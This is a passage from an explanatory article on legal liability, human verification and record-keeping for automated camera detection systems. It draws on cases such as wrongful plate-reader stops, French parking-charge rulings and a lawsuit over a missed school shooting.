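Under federal civil-rights law, the officer can avoid liability unless he broke a clearly established rule. Because no court has ruled on event-detection video, his lawyers could argue that no such rule covered the stop, though they would have to defend his use of force separately. The city has no such immunity, but the man would have to show that its own policy or custom caused the violation. A written decision to send out gun alerts unchecked is a policy, and the results of the city's trial of the system would be good evidence that it knew the risk.

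Cases involving plate readers suggest how much harm such errors can do. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a family, including children, at gunpoint because their car's plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle from another state. The case ended in a $1.9 million settlement, according to an Associated Press report that NYU Law (2026) cites in a court brief. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm, describes a case in which police arrested three people in a red Alfa Romeo after a search turned up a similar-looking car, although theirs had been five miles from the crime. One passenger spent nearly a month in jail.

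A city that pays a settlement like that might try to recover some of the money from its supplier. Whether it can will depend largely on the contract and on what the supplier disclosed, so a buyer should ask for the wet-night test results in writing.

### Penalties that nobody looked at

In November 2018 a camera system in Ningbo, eastern China, mistook an advertisement on a passing bus for a jaywalker. It matched the face in the advertisement to Dong Mingzhu, the head of the air-conditioner maker Gree, and a public screen displayed her as an offender. Police deleted the record and promised to upgrade the system. Anyone who had checked the picture before it was displayed would probably have noticed the bus. Dong was famous enough for the mistake to make the news, but someone less well known might have had to prove that they weren't there.

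French courts have dealt with that problem in parking cases. Some cities use cars that drive around reading number plates and send the data to an officer elsewhere. According to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, these cars have caused errors to rise since 2021 because no officer checks on the spot. In a dispute over a Paris parking charge, the commission that hears parking appeals ruled against the driver because she hadn't shown that the recorded location was wrong, according to Service-Public.fr.

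She took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. It ruled in November 2024 that a sworn officer must verify the car's location before a charge goes out, using photographs that show clearly enough where the car is. The officer can do this remotely (Conseil d'État, 2024). The appeals commission had already decided in January 2024 that if a driver disputes the car's location, the town must produce evidence of it (CCSP, *Fiche d'analyse de la décision*, 2024).

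Checking photographs is practical even on a large scale. French authorities issued about 12 million of these charges in 2022, worth at least €204 million, according to a report for the Assemblée nationale. If an officer spent 30 seconds on each, checking them all would take 100,000 hours, a year's work for about 62 full-time staff.

Under the French rule, a town also loses its parking charge if it can't show where the car was. Rickmon complained that the Peoria police had no records of how often ShotSpotter was wrong. The court acknowledged this but upheld the stop. It is odd that a driver disputing a small charge gets better protection than a man police stopped at gunpoint.

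### What the records have to show

The French railway's use of detection software during the trial led to only one offence report. The software flagged someone in a tunnel closed to the public, and a video operator looked at the live images, saw the offence and sent a security team. The report names the operator and doesn't mention the software. The Comité d'évaluation accepted this because a person had actually observed the offence.

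That is reasonable for proving the offence, since the operator could testify to what he saw. But a defence lawyer who reads the report can't tell that software picked out this person, so can't ask whether it picks out some people more than others. An auditor who counts offence reports would conclude that the software had contributed to none. Adding a line about the software's alert would fix both problems. Leaving it out would be worse if nobody had reviewed the alert, because no operator would have seen anything.

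To reconstruct what went wrong at the bus station, a court or auditor would need:

- the original clip, including the minute before the alert
- the score, the threshold, the camera's settings and the exact version of the software, so that an expert can run the clip again
- who last changed the threshold, when and why
- everyone who received the alert, whether anyone opened the clip, and any cancellation
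- what the dispatcher told the officer, and what the officer found

The Comité d'évaluation reports that the software at SNCF recorded which user had handled each alert. RATP's staff signed a register at the start of every shift, which shows who was on duty but not who closed a particular alert.

Records also have to last long enough for someone to bring a claim. Flock Safety's *Washington Court of Appeals Upholds Automated License Plate Readers as Constitutional* describes a stolen-vehicle case in which the court refused to exclude the evidence even though some plate-reader images had been deleted after 30 days under a routine policy. Flock, whose cameras took the images, welcomed the ruling. People in most American states have at least two years to bring a civil-rights claim, so the man with the umbrella might well find a lawyer after the clip had been deleted. Keeping every recording for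 two years would create the archive of people's movements that critics fear. A department could instead keep only the clips behind alerts, and restrict access to them unless someone complains or gets hurt.

The supplier may hold the records on its own servers. Knutsson reports in *Court rules license plate reader images are public records* that a county judge in Washington ruled that Flock's images were public records even though the police didn't physically hold them. The ruling helps people find out what a system recorded, but it could also let a stranger request pictures of someone else's car. For alerts, it would be safer to give the full file to the person involved, the court and an auditor, and publish only the totals.

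### Events that leave no alert

The victim of a missed event may never learn that the camera was supposed to detect anything. The US Constitution doesn't generally oblige police to protect a particular person from violence by someone else, so the victim may have little chance of successfully suing the city, though the companies are easier to sue.

Antonyous Henin, who survived the Antioch High School shooting, filed claims in May 2026 against Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations (Security Business, *Legal Brief*, 2026). He accuses Omnilert of defective design, failing to warn about the software's limits, and misleading marketing that promised detection "before a shot is fired". He accuses System Integrations of negligently configuring and positioning the cameras.

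Omnilert has said the gunman wasn't close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading. That may help it against the claim of defective design, but it makes the alleged failure to warn more important, because the school district needed to know how close a gunman had to be before it relied on the system. It also raises the question of whether whoever chose the camera locations shares responsibility.

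Police forces could make missed events much easier to investigate by keeping the scores that didn't trigger an alert. The hypothetical city with 1,000 cameras produces 8.64 million scores a day. At 20 bytes each, a year of scores would take up about 63 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. The scores also contain no images of anyone.

If someone is stabbed at ten past eleven, an investigator can look up the system's score for that camera and minute. If the score was 0.58 and the threshold was 0.6, the department should explain its threshold. If the score was 0.02 and the attack is clearly visible on the video, the supplier should explain why the system missed it. If the attack took place just outside the picture, the investigator can ask who positioned the camera. If there are no scores at all for that evening, the investigator can ask who was supposed to notice that the system had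 stopped working.
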